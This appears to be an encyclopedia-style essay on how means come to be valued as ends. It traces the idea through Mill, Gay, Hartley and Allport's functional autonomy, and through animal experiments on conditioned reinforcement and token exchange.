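# Instrumental preference formation: how means come to be valued

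## Wanting a thing as a means and wanting it as an end

Instrumental preference formation is the process by which people and animals come to want things because those things lead to something else they want. Money is the standard example. Infants don't want banknotes, but most people come to want them as they learn what money buys. Similarly, an animal can come to want tokens that it can exchange for food, and a person may want to practise a dull skill for the sake of a job.

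The hypothesis that many preferences form this way arose in several fields. John Stuart Mill proposed it in the nineteenth century, using money as his example of a means that people come to love for itself. Psychologists of learning reached it through experiments on animals, economists through the study of changing tastes, and computer scientists through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The harder question in all these fields is whether such a preference continues to depend on the thing that made it useful or later persists without it.

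### Preferences that rest on other preferences

A preference is a ranking of one thing above another that, other things equal, guides choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preference from notions like "good" because a preference belongs to somebody and compares things, while "good" can apply to one thing alone and need not express anyone's point of view. An end is something that a person or animal wants for itself. A means is something that makes an end more likely, whether or not anybody also wants it for itself, so the same thing can be both a means and an end.

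David Hume distinguished means from ends by repeatedly asking why a person wants something. *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief* (Cox, 2020) quotes his example of a man who exercises to keep his health, and who wants health because sickness is painful. When asked why he hates pain, the man can give no further reason. Avoiding pain is his end, and exercise and health are means to it.

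This man's preference for a run over an afternoon on the sofa is a derived preference: it holds only because of a further end and a belief about what leads to it. A great deal of ordinary preference is like this. Whether somebody would rather have a load of wood or a load of bricks depends, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. A fundamental preference, by contrast, rests on no further preference. (Some philosophers say "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" for derived and fundamental.)

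A derived preference rests on an end and a belief in two ways. The end and the belief ground the preference, meaning they make it hold here and now, much as the position of the pieces on a chessboard makes it true that a king is in check. They also justify it, because they are the reasons the person could properly give for it. In a mind that works well, the two relations occur together, but a preference can also persist when nothing the person believes supports it any longer.

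Grounding is different from causing. News of a friend's death may cause someone to lose their taste for parties, but parties were never a means to keeping the friend alive, and the taste for them may have been fundamental all along. A preference is fundamental as long as no further preference underlies it, even if it is not innate or permanent and can change with new information.

If every preference depended on another, the chain of preferences would have to be infinite or circular. A finite brain cannot store an infinite chain, and a circle is a poor justification. Somebody who prefers philosophy to banking because she prefers thought to money, and thought to money because she prefers philosophy to banking, has given no reason for either preference. Most people, when asked for their reasons, eventually reach something they just like. A preference can be intrinsic even if it holds only in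 some circumstances. For example, someone may want wealth as an end but stop wanting it if it would drive envious neighbours to murder.

A preference can also be both derived and fundamental. A citizen may prefer democracy to dictatorship because she thinks it curbs corruption, and also prefer it for itself. We can describe her as having one preference with two supports, which would survive the loss of either, or as having two preferences with the same content. The second description fits the definitions above better, because each preference is then of only one kind. Her behaviour could be the same under both descriptions, and either will do as long as we remember that finding a reason for a preference does not show that the preference rests on that reason alone.

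### The train ticket

Take a commuter for whom arriving at work on time is worth 10 and arriving late is worth 0. In life, punctuality would be one more link in a chain like Hume's, leading on to wages and what wages buy, but here it can stand as the end. A train ticket gives her a 0.8 chance of arriving on time and a bus ticket a 0.5 chance. The tickets cost the same and she cares about nothing else in the journey. Each ticket is then worth its chance of success multiplied by what success is worth:

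- train ticket: 0.8 × 10 = 8
- bus ticket: 0.5 × 10 = 5

She prefers the train ticket. Then she reads that the train drivers are on strike, which cuts the train's chance of getting her there on time to 0.1. The train ticket is now worth 1 and the bus ticket is still worth 5. Her preference between the tickets has reversed, although arriving on time is still worth 10 to her.

In decision theory, a means gains or loses value as the end becomes more or less likely given the means. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and who may well lose that preference if she stops believing this. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued similarly in 1977 that many apparent changes in taste leave the underlying tastes unchanged.

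News can also change the other number in the multiplication, the value of arriving on time. Suppose the commuter learns that her office is closed for the day. The train still has a 0.8 chance of getting her there on time, but getting there is now worth nothing to her, so the value of both tickets falls to 0.

### The weak and the strong version

The hypothesis comes in two versions. On the weak version, the commuter's liking for the train ticket always depends on the end it serves. The strike removes seven of the liking's eight units, and a strike that stopped every train would remove the eighth. On the strong version, years of punctual trains have led her to want the ticket for itself, and some of the liking stays when the ticket is no longer useful. The ticket has become an acquired end, meaning something a person first wanted as a means, or felt nothing about, and has learned to want for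 itself. Its past usefulness caused her to like it but is no longer her reason for liking it.

The strong version does not require the derived part to disappear. The simplest way to picture the mixture is as a sum. If *p* is the chance that the ticket brings the end, *E* the worth of the end, and *r* whatever the ticket is worth to her for itself, then the ticket is worth *p* × *E* + *r*. The weak version sets *r* at zero. Here are the values for a commuter with no residue, one with a residue of 2 and one with a residue of 6, assuming that nobody has grown fond of the bus:

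| Situation | Bus ticket | Train ticket, *r* = 0 | Train ticket, *r* = 2 | Train ticket, *r* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 5 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Strike | 5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Office closed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

A commuter with a residue of 6 keeps taking the train during the strike, which an observer would notice, but one with a residue of 2 takes the train on ordinary days and the bus during the strike, just as the weak version predicts. Measuring how strongly she likes the train ticket would help only a little, because a liking of 3 during the strike could come from a residue of 2 or from a belief that the train's chance is 0.3. The closed office is a better test because the end is then worth nothing, so *p* × *E* is zero whatever she believes about trains, and any remaining preference for the train ticket must have some other source.

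To tell whether someone wants a means for its own sake, we can check whether she still seeks it once the end is worthless to her. For this test to work, the ticket must not serve another end, such as a warm seat or resale. She must also have disliked or ignored trains before they became useful, or her liking may predate their usefulness. And she must have taken in the news. People often hear a fact without applying it to their plans, so a commuter who reads about the closure over breakfast and still walks to the station may just not have updated her preference. If she no longer wants to buy a ticket when reminded of the closure at the ticket machine, her preference was derived and out of date.

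Some philosophers think that a desire for a means cannot outlast the desire for its end. In Smith and Harcourt (2004), *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality*, Michael Smith treats instrumental rationality as coherence between what a person wants for itself and what she believes about means. He points out, in a passage that Cox quotes, that an instrumental desire disappears at once when the person loses either the end or the belief. Smith infers that wanting a train ticket, for example, is just wanting to be on time and believing that the train will make this possible, when the two are suitably connected. If he is right, there is no separate desire for the ticket that could remain after the end or the belief is gone.

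On the rival picture, the desire for the means is a separate state caused by the other two. Cox grants that this state could keep depending on its causes, as a light depends on its switch, but he thinks the dependence would sometimes fail and leave "stray" desires for means with no end behind them. He writes that if the phenomenon exists, "it remains unobserved", and he counts this in Smith's favour, though he treats the question as empirical. Pruss (2010), in *Instrumental desire*, turns the same thought into an argument. Pruss holds that mental life has inertia, so a separate desire for the ticket would outlast the belief for a while. Someone would then desire the ticket as a means while no longer thinking it a means to anything, which Pruss takes to be a contradiction.

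The commuter on her way to a closed office seems to have a stray desire, and so does the shopper who knows from his list that he wants milk but has forgotten what it was for. Calling such desires "unobserved" therefore seems too strong. More importantly, this debate cannot settle the choice between the weak and the strong version, whoever wins it, because Smith's observation concerns desires that are merely instrumental. If a liking for the ticket survived the loss of its purpose because the ticket had become an end, the liking would no longer be instrumental and would not count against Smith.

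Another of Pruss's arguments helps define the residue. Someone who wants an end with a certain strength, and is sure that a means is both necessary and sufficient for it, has reason to want the means exactly that much. Any further motivation to pursue the means is not instrumental. In the comments, Heath White doubted that desires have strengths that add up like forces, and the sum above is certainly a simplification. But even without the arithmetic, any motivation that the desire for the end and the belief about the means can't account for is a desire for the means for its own sake.

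### Conditioning and reward

Much of the evidence comes from animals, and the terms used to describe it come from the study of conditioning. In classical conditioning, an event that initially means nothing to the animal, such as a light, regularly comes just before something that matters to it, such as food. After enough pairings, the animal responds to the light alone, for instance by salivating. In instrumental conditioning, the food depends on what the animal does. If pressing a lever brings food, the animal presses it more often.

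A reinforcer is an event that strengthens the behaviour it follows. A primary reinforcer, such as food, does this without having been paired with another reward. A conditioned reinforcer, called a secondary reinforcer in older texts, is a once neutral event that strengthens behaviour after being paired with a reward. If a rat has learned to connect a light with food and will press a lever just to switch the light on, the light has become a conditioned reinforcer.

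Extinction is the fading of a learned response when the reward stops coming. The word also refers to the procedure. An experimenter who tests a rat "in extinction" withholds the food and sees what the rat does based on past learning. Fading does not show that the animal only ever wanted the food, because an animal that had come to want a light as an end could also stop wanting it after seeing it many times without food. Fading also does not prove that the learning is gone. *On the origin of the reward function* (Francesco Rigoli, 2025) reports that classically conditioned responses that have faded in one chamber can return in another.

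Rigoli describes choice using two terms from reinforcement learning. The reward function assigns each outcome a value for how good it is in itself for the learner, with negative values for things to avoid, such as pain. The transition function represents the learner's beliefs about what leads to what. In his example, a person in a kitchen believes that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. Her reward function gives the chocolate a value of 10 and the fridge a value of 0. Opening the fridge is therefore worth 9 to her (0.9 × 10), although she does not care about fridges.

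The commuter's reward function starts with 10 for arriving on time and 0 for the ticket, and the strike changes only her beliefs about what leads to what. On the weak version of the hypothesis, the ticket's reward stays at 0 however many times she uses it, while on the strong version, learning changes that reward. Rigoli remarks that researchers have rarely asked directly whether initially neutral outcomes can enter the reward function in this way.

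A rat that works for a conditioned reinforcer, such as a light that has been paired with food, does not thereby show that it wants the light as an end. It may want the light only because it expects food to follow. Withholding the food, like the strike, changes what the rat can expect the light to bring. Devaluation, which corresponds to the closed office, makes the food itself worthless to the rat before the test.

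## Mill and Allport on means that become ends

Mill defended the strong version of the hypothesis in *Utilitarianism* (1863), long before anyone tested it on rats. He argued that people who first want money, fame or virtue for what it brings can come to want it for itself. He needed this claim to close a gap in his ethics, and was not mainly interested in how desires form.

### Money as a part of happiness

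Mill held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. So he had to show that people desire happiness and never desire anything else. But they plainly seem to desire other things, and Mill grants that the desire for virtue is as real as the desire for pleasure, though less universal.

His answer relies on the example of money. At first, coins have no more appeal than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and their worth lies entirely in what they will buy. But people come to associate money with satisfying their other desires, which gives it an appeal of its own. Mill's evidence is that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires that money serves fade. In that case, in the sum used for the commuter's train ticket, *p* × *E* shrinks while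 the total rises, so the residue *r* must be growing.

People come to value power and fame in a similar way. Mill allows that both may give some pleasure from the start, but they attract people mostly by helping them get nearly everything else they want. He thinks virtue also begins as a means, which people at first want only because it brings pleasure and, above all, protects them from pain. Some later come to love it for itself, and want it even when it brings none of its usual benefits. Mill wants utilitarians to encourage this love of virtue as much as they can, because it makes people a blessing to others, whereas the love of money, power or fame often makes them harmful.

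When someone wants money or virtue for itself, Mill says, he wants it as "part of happiness", meaning that having it makes him happy and failing to get it makes him unhappy. Music and health are parts of happiness in the same sense. A music lover doesn't listen to obtain some further thing called happiness. If everything people want for itself is a part of happiness, and they want everything else as a means to happiness, then they desire nothing but happiness, which closes the gap in the proof. Mill treats the premise as a question of fact, and expects careful self-observation, helped by observation of other people, to confirm it.

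### Gay and Hartley

John Gay, a clergyman, used the money example more than a century before Mill, in a dissertation of 1731, to explain why people approve of virtue without thinking of their own interest. Ernest Albee's *A History of English Utilitarianism* (1901) quotes the central passage, which compares conduct with reasoning. Someone checking a proposition stops at a truth she already accepts rather than tracing it back to an axiom. Likewise, people stop at a known means to happiness, and they use these "resting places" so often that they forget what first led them there. A student's only immediate desire is for knowledge, and a dandy's is to please by his dress.

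Gay still thought that each person's own happiness was the ultimate end. He described the resting places as substitutes that people mistake for principles. His view falls somewhere between the weak and the strong version. The means motivates a person in its own right in daily life, but only because she has lost track of her reasons. Mill went further, since his miser is not mistaken about what he wants.

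David Hartley, a physician, credited Gay with the idea and built a psychology on it in 1749. In his scheme, the pleasures of the senses generate those of imagination, then ambition, self-interest, sympathy, the love of God and finally the moral sense, and the later ones reshape the earlier. Albee finds the details hardly plausible. Hartley also denied that people start life with a general desire for happiness. In his view, self-interest is acquired just as sympathy is, so the fact that sympathy is acquired doesn't show that it is self-interest in disguise.

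### Are coins a part of pleasure?

Mill defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, pointed out that money is neither, so it can't literally be a part of happiness, as Mill had called it. Sidgwick attributed this to loose wording in a book for general readers, and thought Mill's other term for such things, "sources" of happiness, was closer to what Mill meant. On this reading, Mill is contrasting someone who values money only for what it buys with a miser, who gets pleasure from merely knowing he has it.

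G. E. Moore was much less forgiving in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asks whether Mill thinks that the actual coins are in his mind, among his pleasant feelings. If coins and feelings are not distinct, Moore says, then nothing is distinct from anything. Mill says that money is desirable only as a means, but admits that people desire it for itself. Moore accuses him of trying to resolve this contradiction by treating a means to an end as part of that end. Mill's hedonism, the doctrine that pleasure alone is good as an end, depends on distinguishing means from ends. Moore traces the confusion to the word "end", which can mean either what people desire or what is desirable.

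John Skorupski reads Mill more sympathetically in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)* (2005). Skorupski argues that when Mill calls something a part of happiness, Mill means that a person desires the thing itself because she thinks of it as enjoyable. A generous woman takes pleasure in the prospect of giving a present, but she isn't giving it to get that pleasure, and her desire to give doesn't derive from a desire for pleasure. On this reading, Mill doesn't have to claim that the coins themselves are in his head. The reading also makes his conclusion that people desire only happiness weaker than it sounds, because it now means that people enjoy the thought of whatever they desire for itself, however varied those things are.

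Mill's psychological claim does not depend on his proof. He could be right that people learn to want money for itself even if he is wrong that happiness is the only good and that money can be a part of it. Moore disputes the conclusions Mill draws from this observation, but does not deny that some people want money for itself.

Sidgwick's reading does raise a problem for the psychological claim. If the miser wants only the pleasure of knowing that he is rich, his gold is still a means, though to a different end. He should be willing to let a thief replace the gold with painted lead, provided he never found out. A miser who would object to this in advance wants the gold itself. Mill's two signs, the hoarding and the growth of the desire, don't distinguish these two misers.

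### Allport's functional autonomy

Mill's claim reappeared in psychology as a theory of adult motives in general. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued against psychologists who traced everything adults want to a few instincts or needs shared by all humans. William McDougall, for example, derived both a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac and an old philanthropist's kindness from the parental instinct. Psychoanalysts traced motives to sex in much the same way. Allport thought no list of shared instincts or needs could account for the variety of things people pursue.

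Allport held that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them. "Whatever bond remains," he wrote, "is historical, not functional." A tree grows from a seed, but the seed doesn't feed the grown tree. So a psychologist who discovers why a woman first took up the piano may have learned little about why she plays now. This is the distinction between what caused a preference and what grounds it, applied to a whole personality.

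Allport took much of this from Robert Woodworth's *Dynamic Psychology* (1918). Woodworth used "mechanism" for any course of behaviour that brings about an adjustment, and "drive" for the neural process that sets mechanisms going. A hungry animal must take many steps before it can eat, and each step supplies the drive for the next. At first the steps serve only to get food. Woodworth proposed that some of them become active directly over time, and the means becomes "an object of interest on its own account". Hunger, fear and sex still motivate an experienced person, but they no longer account for everything that person does.

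Allport's functional autonomy covers more than acquired ends. It also includes tics, phobias, daily rhythms and a baby's repeated dropping of a spoon, because each continues without whatever started it. But something can continue without anyone wanting it, as Mill saw when he separated will from desire. He wrote that will starts as the offspring of desire and then comes under the control of habit, so that "we may will from habit what we no longer desire for itself". He had in mind both people of firm virtue, who act well with no thought of pleasure, and people who keep up a harmful indulgence against their considered preference. Before we count any of Allport's cases as a new end, we have to ask whether habit would explain it just as well.

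### The sailor, the miser and the workman

Allport describes a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker who doesn't need the sea for anything, yet he craves it, and the craving grows as his seafaring days recede. Habit is a poor explanation, since the banker is not repeating anything he used to do. Slow fading of a learned response doesn't explain the craving either, because a fading response should not get stronger. But the example may not show a means becoming an end, because the sailor may have enjoyed the wind and the company from his first voyage. In that case, he went to sea for the wages and found something he was always going to like.

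Behaviourists of the time had another explanation, which they called cross-conditioning. If an angler has always fished in sun and wind on mild June days, similar weather, or just the date, may make him want to go fishing when he is at home in the city. Allport considered this a trivial principle that made people's interests depend on chance stimuli. Cross-conditioning might well explain why the sailor's longing starts on a particular morning, but it doesn't show whether he longs for the sea itself or for something it used to give him.

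The miser learned thrift when he was poor and goes on hoarding now that he is rich. He may have come to want money for itself, as Mill thought, or he may still fear poverty and be calmed by looking at his savings. The psychologist Judson Brown, in his textbook *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), treats the rewarding effects of money in this second way, as a reduction of anxiety. Money would then be a means to relief, and the miser's preference would still be derived. His case is also hard to settle because money has so many uses. Closing one office would make the commuter's ticket useless, but a rich man can always imagine a disaster in which he would need his savings.

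Allport's workman does careful work even though neither his job nor anybody's praise depends on it, and even when his standards cost him money. Habit could explain part of this, since a man who has cut clean joints for years will tend to keep cutting them. But Allport adds that the man cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, which suggests that he cares how the work turns out. If he would also stay late to redo an apprentice's botched joint, a habit of movement would not explain that. He might still be doing it to keep his self-respect, in which case good work would be a means to self-respect.

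These three are the most persuasive of Allport's examples, but they are more illustrations than evidence. He offers them as common sense, and says only that the sailor "may have" come to love the sea while earning his living. Nobody had measured how the sailor felt about the sea before he began working on it.

Some of Allport's other human cases point to a distinction he doesn't draw. A student enrols in a course because it meets at a convenient hour, and ends up absorbed in the subject for life. A mother who at first looks after her baby out of duty, or fear of the neighbours, comes to love the child and stands by him even when he grows up to be a criminal. Both started with a means and acquired an end. But the convenient hour only led the student to take the course, where he discovered that he liked the subject. It didn't make the subject appealing in the way Mill thought the pleasures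 money buys make money appealing. Cases like these support the claim that a means can become an end, but not Mill's explanation of how it happens.

Elsewhere Allport's own wording suggests habit. He cites a finding from industry that workers who speed up to earn a bonus keep working faster after employers withdraw the bonus, and he calls this a "habit of working at a faster tempo". Phobias that develop after a battle or an accident don't fit the hypothesis either, because people didn't seek the battle or accident as a means to anything.

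### Sated rats, long paths and scratching

Allport welcomed evidence from animals, though he did not think a principle of human psychology needed it. In his account of J. D. Dodson's work (1917), rats that would learn a habit only when they had a specific need, such as hunger, often kept performing it after they had eaten their fill. This is his best animal case for the strong version, because a full stomach removes much of the value of food, and in this respect it resembles the later devaluation test. Still, the rats may have continued out of habit, they may have liked the taste of the food even when full, or they may not have learned that food is worth less to them when they are full. To show that they wanted the activity for itself, an experimenter would need further evidence, such as full rats learning a new response just for the chance to perform the old one.

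H. C. Gilhousen (1933) trained rats to take a long and difficult path to a goal. When he offered them a short, easy path, they kept taking the long one for a time, even after they had learned the short one. This is weaker evidence, because the long path still led to the goal, so every trip rewarded the old route. The rats also kept taking it only for a time, as we would expect of a fading habit.

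W. C. Olson (1929) put collodion, a sticky solution that dries to a film, on the ears of rats, which made them scratch and clean. He applied it again four days later, and from then on these rats made significantly more cleaning movements than untreated ones. A month after the start, they were still making a great many, although Olson could find no trace of irritation under a microscope. He had therefore checked that the original cause was gone, which Allport could not do for his sailor. The ears may still have itched in a way that no microscope would reveal. But even if they didn't, nothing suggests that the rats wanted to make the movement they kept making, and Allport himself calls it a "habit spasm". Nor does anything suggest such a want in Allport's molluscs, which burrow in time with the tides and keep up the rhythm for several days in a laboratory without tides.

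The animal evidence therefore shows that behaviour can outlast the conditions that produced it. Only the behaviour of the full rats comes close to showing that an animal had acquired an end, and habit would explain it at least as well.

### McDougall's objection

McDougall had raised the most awkward question for this idea in 1920. If mechanisms can turn into drives, why don't habits gain driving force as people perfect them? Adults have practised walking, talking and getting dressed for decades, yet they seldom do these things for their own sake.

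Allport thought the objection required a change in Woodworth's formula. He now said that a skill acts as a drive only while it is still developing. A toddler walks for the sake of walking, and a learner driver is eager to drive, but once the skill is automatic it goes back to being a means. Some interests last because they are never completed. A scholar never runs out of problems, and a craftsman's skill is never perfect. Allport connected this with experiments in which people who had been interrupted in a task went back to it, even against considerable opposition.

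The amendment fits the scholar and the workman, and perhaps the miser, who can always have more money. It fits the sailor less well, because his longing for the sea is not an unfinished skill. It also undermines the evidence from rats, because a thoroughly learned route is a perfected habit, and under the amended theory such habits seldom supply their own motive. If Gilhousen's rats kept to the long path because the route had become automatic, their behavior did not show a new motive in Allport's sense.

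Allport later distinguished two kinds of functional autonomy in *Pattern and Growth in Personality* (1961). The "perseverative" kind includes addictions, routines and the persistence seen in animals, while the "propriate" kind covers the interests and values that a person regards as central to who she is. The experiments on rats are evidence of the first kind, and Allport's examples of the scholar and the workman, which he supported with little more than everyday observation, belong to the second.

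## How a neutral thing gains value by being paired with reward

The rats in Allport's examples kept doing what they had already learned, so habit could explain their behavior. Experiments on conditioned reinforcement largely avoid this problem because the animal has to learn something new, and it earns only a light or a sound that meant nothing to it before training.

### Working for a light

In the standard experiment, an experimenter repeatedly turns on a light just before giving a rat food, whatever the rat is doing. The rat then gets two levers it has never used. One turns on the light for a couple of seconds but brings no food, and the other does nothing. If the rat learns to press the first lever more than the second, the light has become a conditioned reinforcer. Researchers call this test the acquisition of a new response, and the definition in *The amygdala* includes the second lever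 as a control.

The response has to be new because a rat that had pressed the same lever for food during training might keep pressing out of habit, whether or not it cared about the light. The useless lever serves as a control, since an excited rat may press anything within reach. Rats may also find any change in light or sound mildly interesting, so in more careful versions the second lever turns on a different cue, which the rat has experienced just as often but never with food.

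The effect is reliable, though its size varies from rat to rat. In *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits*, a study of about 1,500 rats, the cue was a lever that appeared before food, and the rats learned to poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear. Some rats, called sign-trackers, approach such a cue, while others, called goal-trackers, go to where the food will arrive. Both kinds worked for the cue, but sign-trackers worked harder. Goal-trackers evidently knew that the cue predicted food, since they went to wait for the food, so a cue's appeal must depend on more than knowing what it predicts.

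### Hull's needs and Skinner's definition

Clark Hull's 1943 theory of learning tied reinforcement to biological needs. The textbook chapter *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* explains that he used unobserved quantities to connect what an experimenter controls, such as hours without food, to what a rat does, such as how fast it runs down an alley. In Hull's theory, food strengthens a response because eating reduces hunger. A light doesn't reduce hunger, so Hull added the principle that a stimulus gains some power to reinforce if it regularly accompanies the reduction of a need. Brown similarly explains the miser as someone whose savings calm his fear of poverty.

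B. F. Skinner defined reinforcers without referring to needs. Thrailkill (2013) explains in *Token reinforcement and resistance to change* that Skinner identified a reinforcer by its effect on the response that produces it, and measured the strength of a response by its rate. This makes conditioned reinforcers easy to identify, but it doesn't explain why pairing works.

Neither theory settles whether the rat wants the light for itself or only because it expects food. The experiment shows that *p* × *E* + *r*, the sum used for the train ticket, is above zero, but not which part is responsible.

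### Chimpanzees and poker chips

The best-known conditioned reinforcers in animal research are the poker chips that John Wolfe gave to six young chimpanzees at Yale in experiments published in 1936. *Payday for Primates* (Natural History, 1947) gives a popular account of the experiments. The chimpanzees showed little interest in the chips until they learned to put a white one into a vending machine to get a grape. They then scrambled for the chips and stole them from one another. Within days they all ignored brass slugs, which fitted the slot but produced no food.

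Wolfe then tested whether the chimpanzees would work for chips. They had already learned to lift a weighted handle for grapes, and they worked just as readily when he replaced the grapes with chips they could spend later. They did no work for slugs. One chimpanzee, Velt, worked only if he could spend each chip at once, and refused when he had to wait an hour. Two others, Moos and Bimba, worked for chips they couldn't spend until the next day.

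In one ten-minute session, Moos lifted an 18-pound handle until he had 185 chips. He nearly always made at least 100 lifts if he started with nothing, but only 13 when Wolfe gave him 30 chips first. Unlike Mill's miser, Moos may have cared less about each extra chip when he already had plenty. But that doesn't fully explain why he stopped at 43 chips when 30 were free and went well past 43 when he had to earn them all. Perhaps he tended to carry on once he was working hard.

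Wolfe also introduced chips of other colours. A blue chip bought two grapes, a red one bought water, and a yellow one bought a ride back to the home cage on the experimenter's shoulders. Thirsty chimpanzees chose red chips over blue ones. When the experimenter put a white rat on the floor beside a female called Bula, who had been buying grapes, she grabbed a yellow chip and rushed to the door. The chimpanzees' preferences among the chips changed with their needs, which fits the weak version of the hypothesis very well.

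J. T. Cowles extended this work in 1937. Thrailkill reports that Cowles found chimpanzees could learn to save tokens until they could exchange them, and could tell tokens that bought food from tokens that didn't. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite both Wolfe and Cowles as evidence that chimpanzees respond to a token much as they respond to food. Some writers thought the tokens must serve as symbols for the chimpanzees. Skinner recalls in *Cumulative Record* that he trained a rat to behave similarly, to show that ordinary conditioning was enough to explain the behavior.

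None of this shows that the chips came to be valued for their own sake, since the white chips could still be exchanged for grapes and the slugs had never been exchangeable for anything. A better candidate for such a change is the behaviour of Trader, a capuchin monkey who had learned at the San Diego zoo to swap bits of wood and straw for visitors' peanuts. A psychologist taught him that he could exchange chips of different colours for different foods. According to Natural History, Trader sometimes handed over green chips, which got him bread that he wouldn't eat, and yellow chips, which got him nothing. He usually did this just after eating a lot of his favourite food.

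People had rewarded Trader for offering all sorts of rubbish, so he had good reason to think that any object might earn a reward, and his trading may not have meant that he had come to enjoy it. *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* describes birds that pushed other objects through the mesh of their cage when they had no tokens. Researchers who saw ravens and capuchins do similar things suggested that the animals exchanged objects for the sake of exchanging, whereas the study of crows and magpies favours the explanation that the birds had learned to associate exchanging with food. Under either explanation, the exchange would attract the animals, and the token itself would matter little.

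### Do tokens keep the value of the food?

If a token is worth only what it buys, an animal's preferences among tokens should match its preferences among foods. *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)* (Addessi, Mancini and colleagues, 2008) tested this with five capuchins. The researchers offered each monkey different amounts of two foods and looked for the ratio at which it chose each equally often. If a monkey chose one Cheerio as often as two pieces of dried fruit, for example, the Cheerio was worth two pieces to it. The researchers then taught the monkeys to exchange three kinds of token for three foods and repeated the procedure with tokens.

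The monkeys' choices were consistent for both food and tokens. If a monkey valued A at twice B, and B at three times C, it should value A at about six times C. The food choices passed this test in 23 of the 24 sessions where the researchers could estimate all three ratios, and the token choices passed in all 12 such sessions. In the other 13 token sessions, a monkey chose one kind of token so reliably that the researchers couldn't measure at least one ratio. In one session, a green chip was worth 2.8 black tubes and a tube was worth 4.3 brass hooks. A chip should then have been worth about twelve hooks, but the monkey never saw an offer of more than six and always took the chip.

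The ratios were higher with tokens than with food, so the monkeys favoured the token for the better food more strongly than they favoured the food itself. There are simpler explanations for this than the token having some value of its own. Addessi and colleagues suggest that the monkeys paid attention to which token was better and neglected how many were on offer. The monkeys also had to exchange tokens one at a time, so choosing a large number of the less valuable tokens meant a longer wait for the last piece of food.

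### When the value has to be there first

In second-order conditioning, an animal first learns that a light comes before food. It then hears a tone before the light, with no food given. The animal soon responds to the tone as well, although the tone has never been paired with food.

Rigoli describes an experiment in which Robert Rescorla trained animals to associate a light with food and a tone with the light, then made the food less valuable, for example by letting the animals eat their fill. The animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. If the tone mattered only because it led to the light and the light led to food, they should have stopped responding to both. Rigoli concludes that the animals treated the tone as an end and the light partly as a means. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because Rescorla measured responses that the cues triggered,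 and an animal may react to a tone without wanting to hear it. Rigoli notes that researchers have not yet repeated the test with animals that work to produce the second-order cue, which here is the tone.

The order of training matters a great deal. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017) played 22 rats two pairs of sounds, A just before B and C just before D, twelve times each. Over the next four days, they followed B with sugar pellets and D with nothing. This procedure is called sensory preconditioning because the rats learn the link between two sounds before either is paired with reward.

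The rats then had two levers. When one lever produced A and the other C, they pressed both rarely and about equally. When the levers produced B and D, they pressed more for B. The rats had learned about A, even though they wouldn't work to hear it. In a later test without levers, they spent more time at the food port when they heard A than when they heard C, so they seem to have worked out that A led to B and B led to food.

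In a second experiment, Sharpe and colleagues gave 15 other rats the same training in the opposite order, so B already signaled food when A first came before it. These rats pressed more for A and B than for C and D, and the difference was about the same size for A as for B. The published analysis combines the two cues and doesn't include a separate test of A against C, so the evidence that these rats worked for A is weaker than the evidence that the first group didn't.

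According to these results, a cue gains value when something the animal already values follows it. A cue doesn't gain value if what it leads to becomes valuable only later, even if the animal can work out that the cue leads to something valuable. Suppose a woman used to walk down a lane to a square, but switched to another road before a bakery opened on the square. She knows that the lane leads to the bakery, but she has never taken it to get there, so the lane should have no special appeal for her.

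The experiments also bear on whether expecting food is enough to explain conditioned reinforcement. The rats expected food after both A and B, but in the first experiment they worked only for B. B seems to have acquired a cached value, one stored from past experience that the rat can use without working out consequences again. However, Sharpe and colleagues removed the food tray during the lever tests, so a rat that thought ahead had little reason to press for any cue. This might explain why the rats didn't work for A, but it makes their work for B harder to explain as a plan to get food.

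### Punishment, safety and disappointment

Cues can also become unpleasant, and they can gain value from something that fails to happen. Rigoli sets out four cases, following the learning theorist Nicholas Mackintosh:

| | The cue signals that it is coming | The cue signals that it is not coming |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The cue becomes attractive. Rats press a lever for a light that used to precede food. | The cue becomes unpleasant. Pigeons prefer a food signal alone to a food signal followed up with a no-food signal. |
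| Punishment | The cue becomes unpleasant. Rats avoid pressing a lever that produces a signal for shock. | The cue becomes attractive. Animals prefer options that produce a safety signal. |

The evidence is strongest for the two cases in which the reward or punishment arrives. The punishment case has some support in people too. In a gambling task, people avoided options whose payouts came with a cue they had learned to associate with punishment.

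Animals choose safety signals, but researchers have not established that animals want these signals for their own sake. An animal may seek the signal only because it means no shock is coming, which would make the preference derived. The evidence on missing rewards comes mainly from one study of pigeons, and those pigeons may have avoided the extra signal because it made food seem less likely.

### Many rewards or many places

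Skinner thought that a conditioned reinforcer would be especially powerful if it had been paired with several kinds of reward. He called these generalized reinforcers and gave money and praise as examples. A light that has only ever signalled food should matter little to an animal that has just eaten. But Skinner wrote in *Verbal Behavior* that a generalized reinforcer frees a response from any one "state of deprivation", so a person may keep talking for approval whether or not she is hungry.

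Skinner's claim combines two ideas. The weaker one is that a token that buys both food and water is useful more often, because its owner is more likely to want at least one of them. This would be true even if the token's value were only the sum of what it can do for each end. The stronger one is that pairing a token with many rewards gives it extra power beyond that sum. Rigoli reports that experiments offer at best modest support for the claim. Part of the trouble is that single-reward and generalized reinforcers have rarely been studied together. DeFulio (2014) points out that nearly all research on animals has used cues that signal a single reward, while most research on people has used generalized reinforcers such as money.

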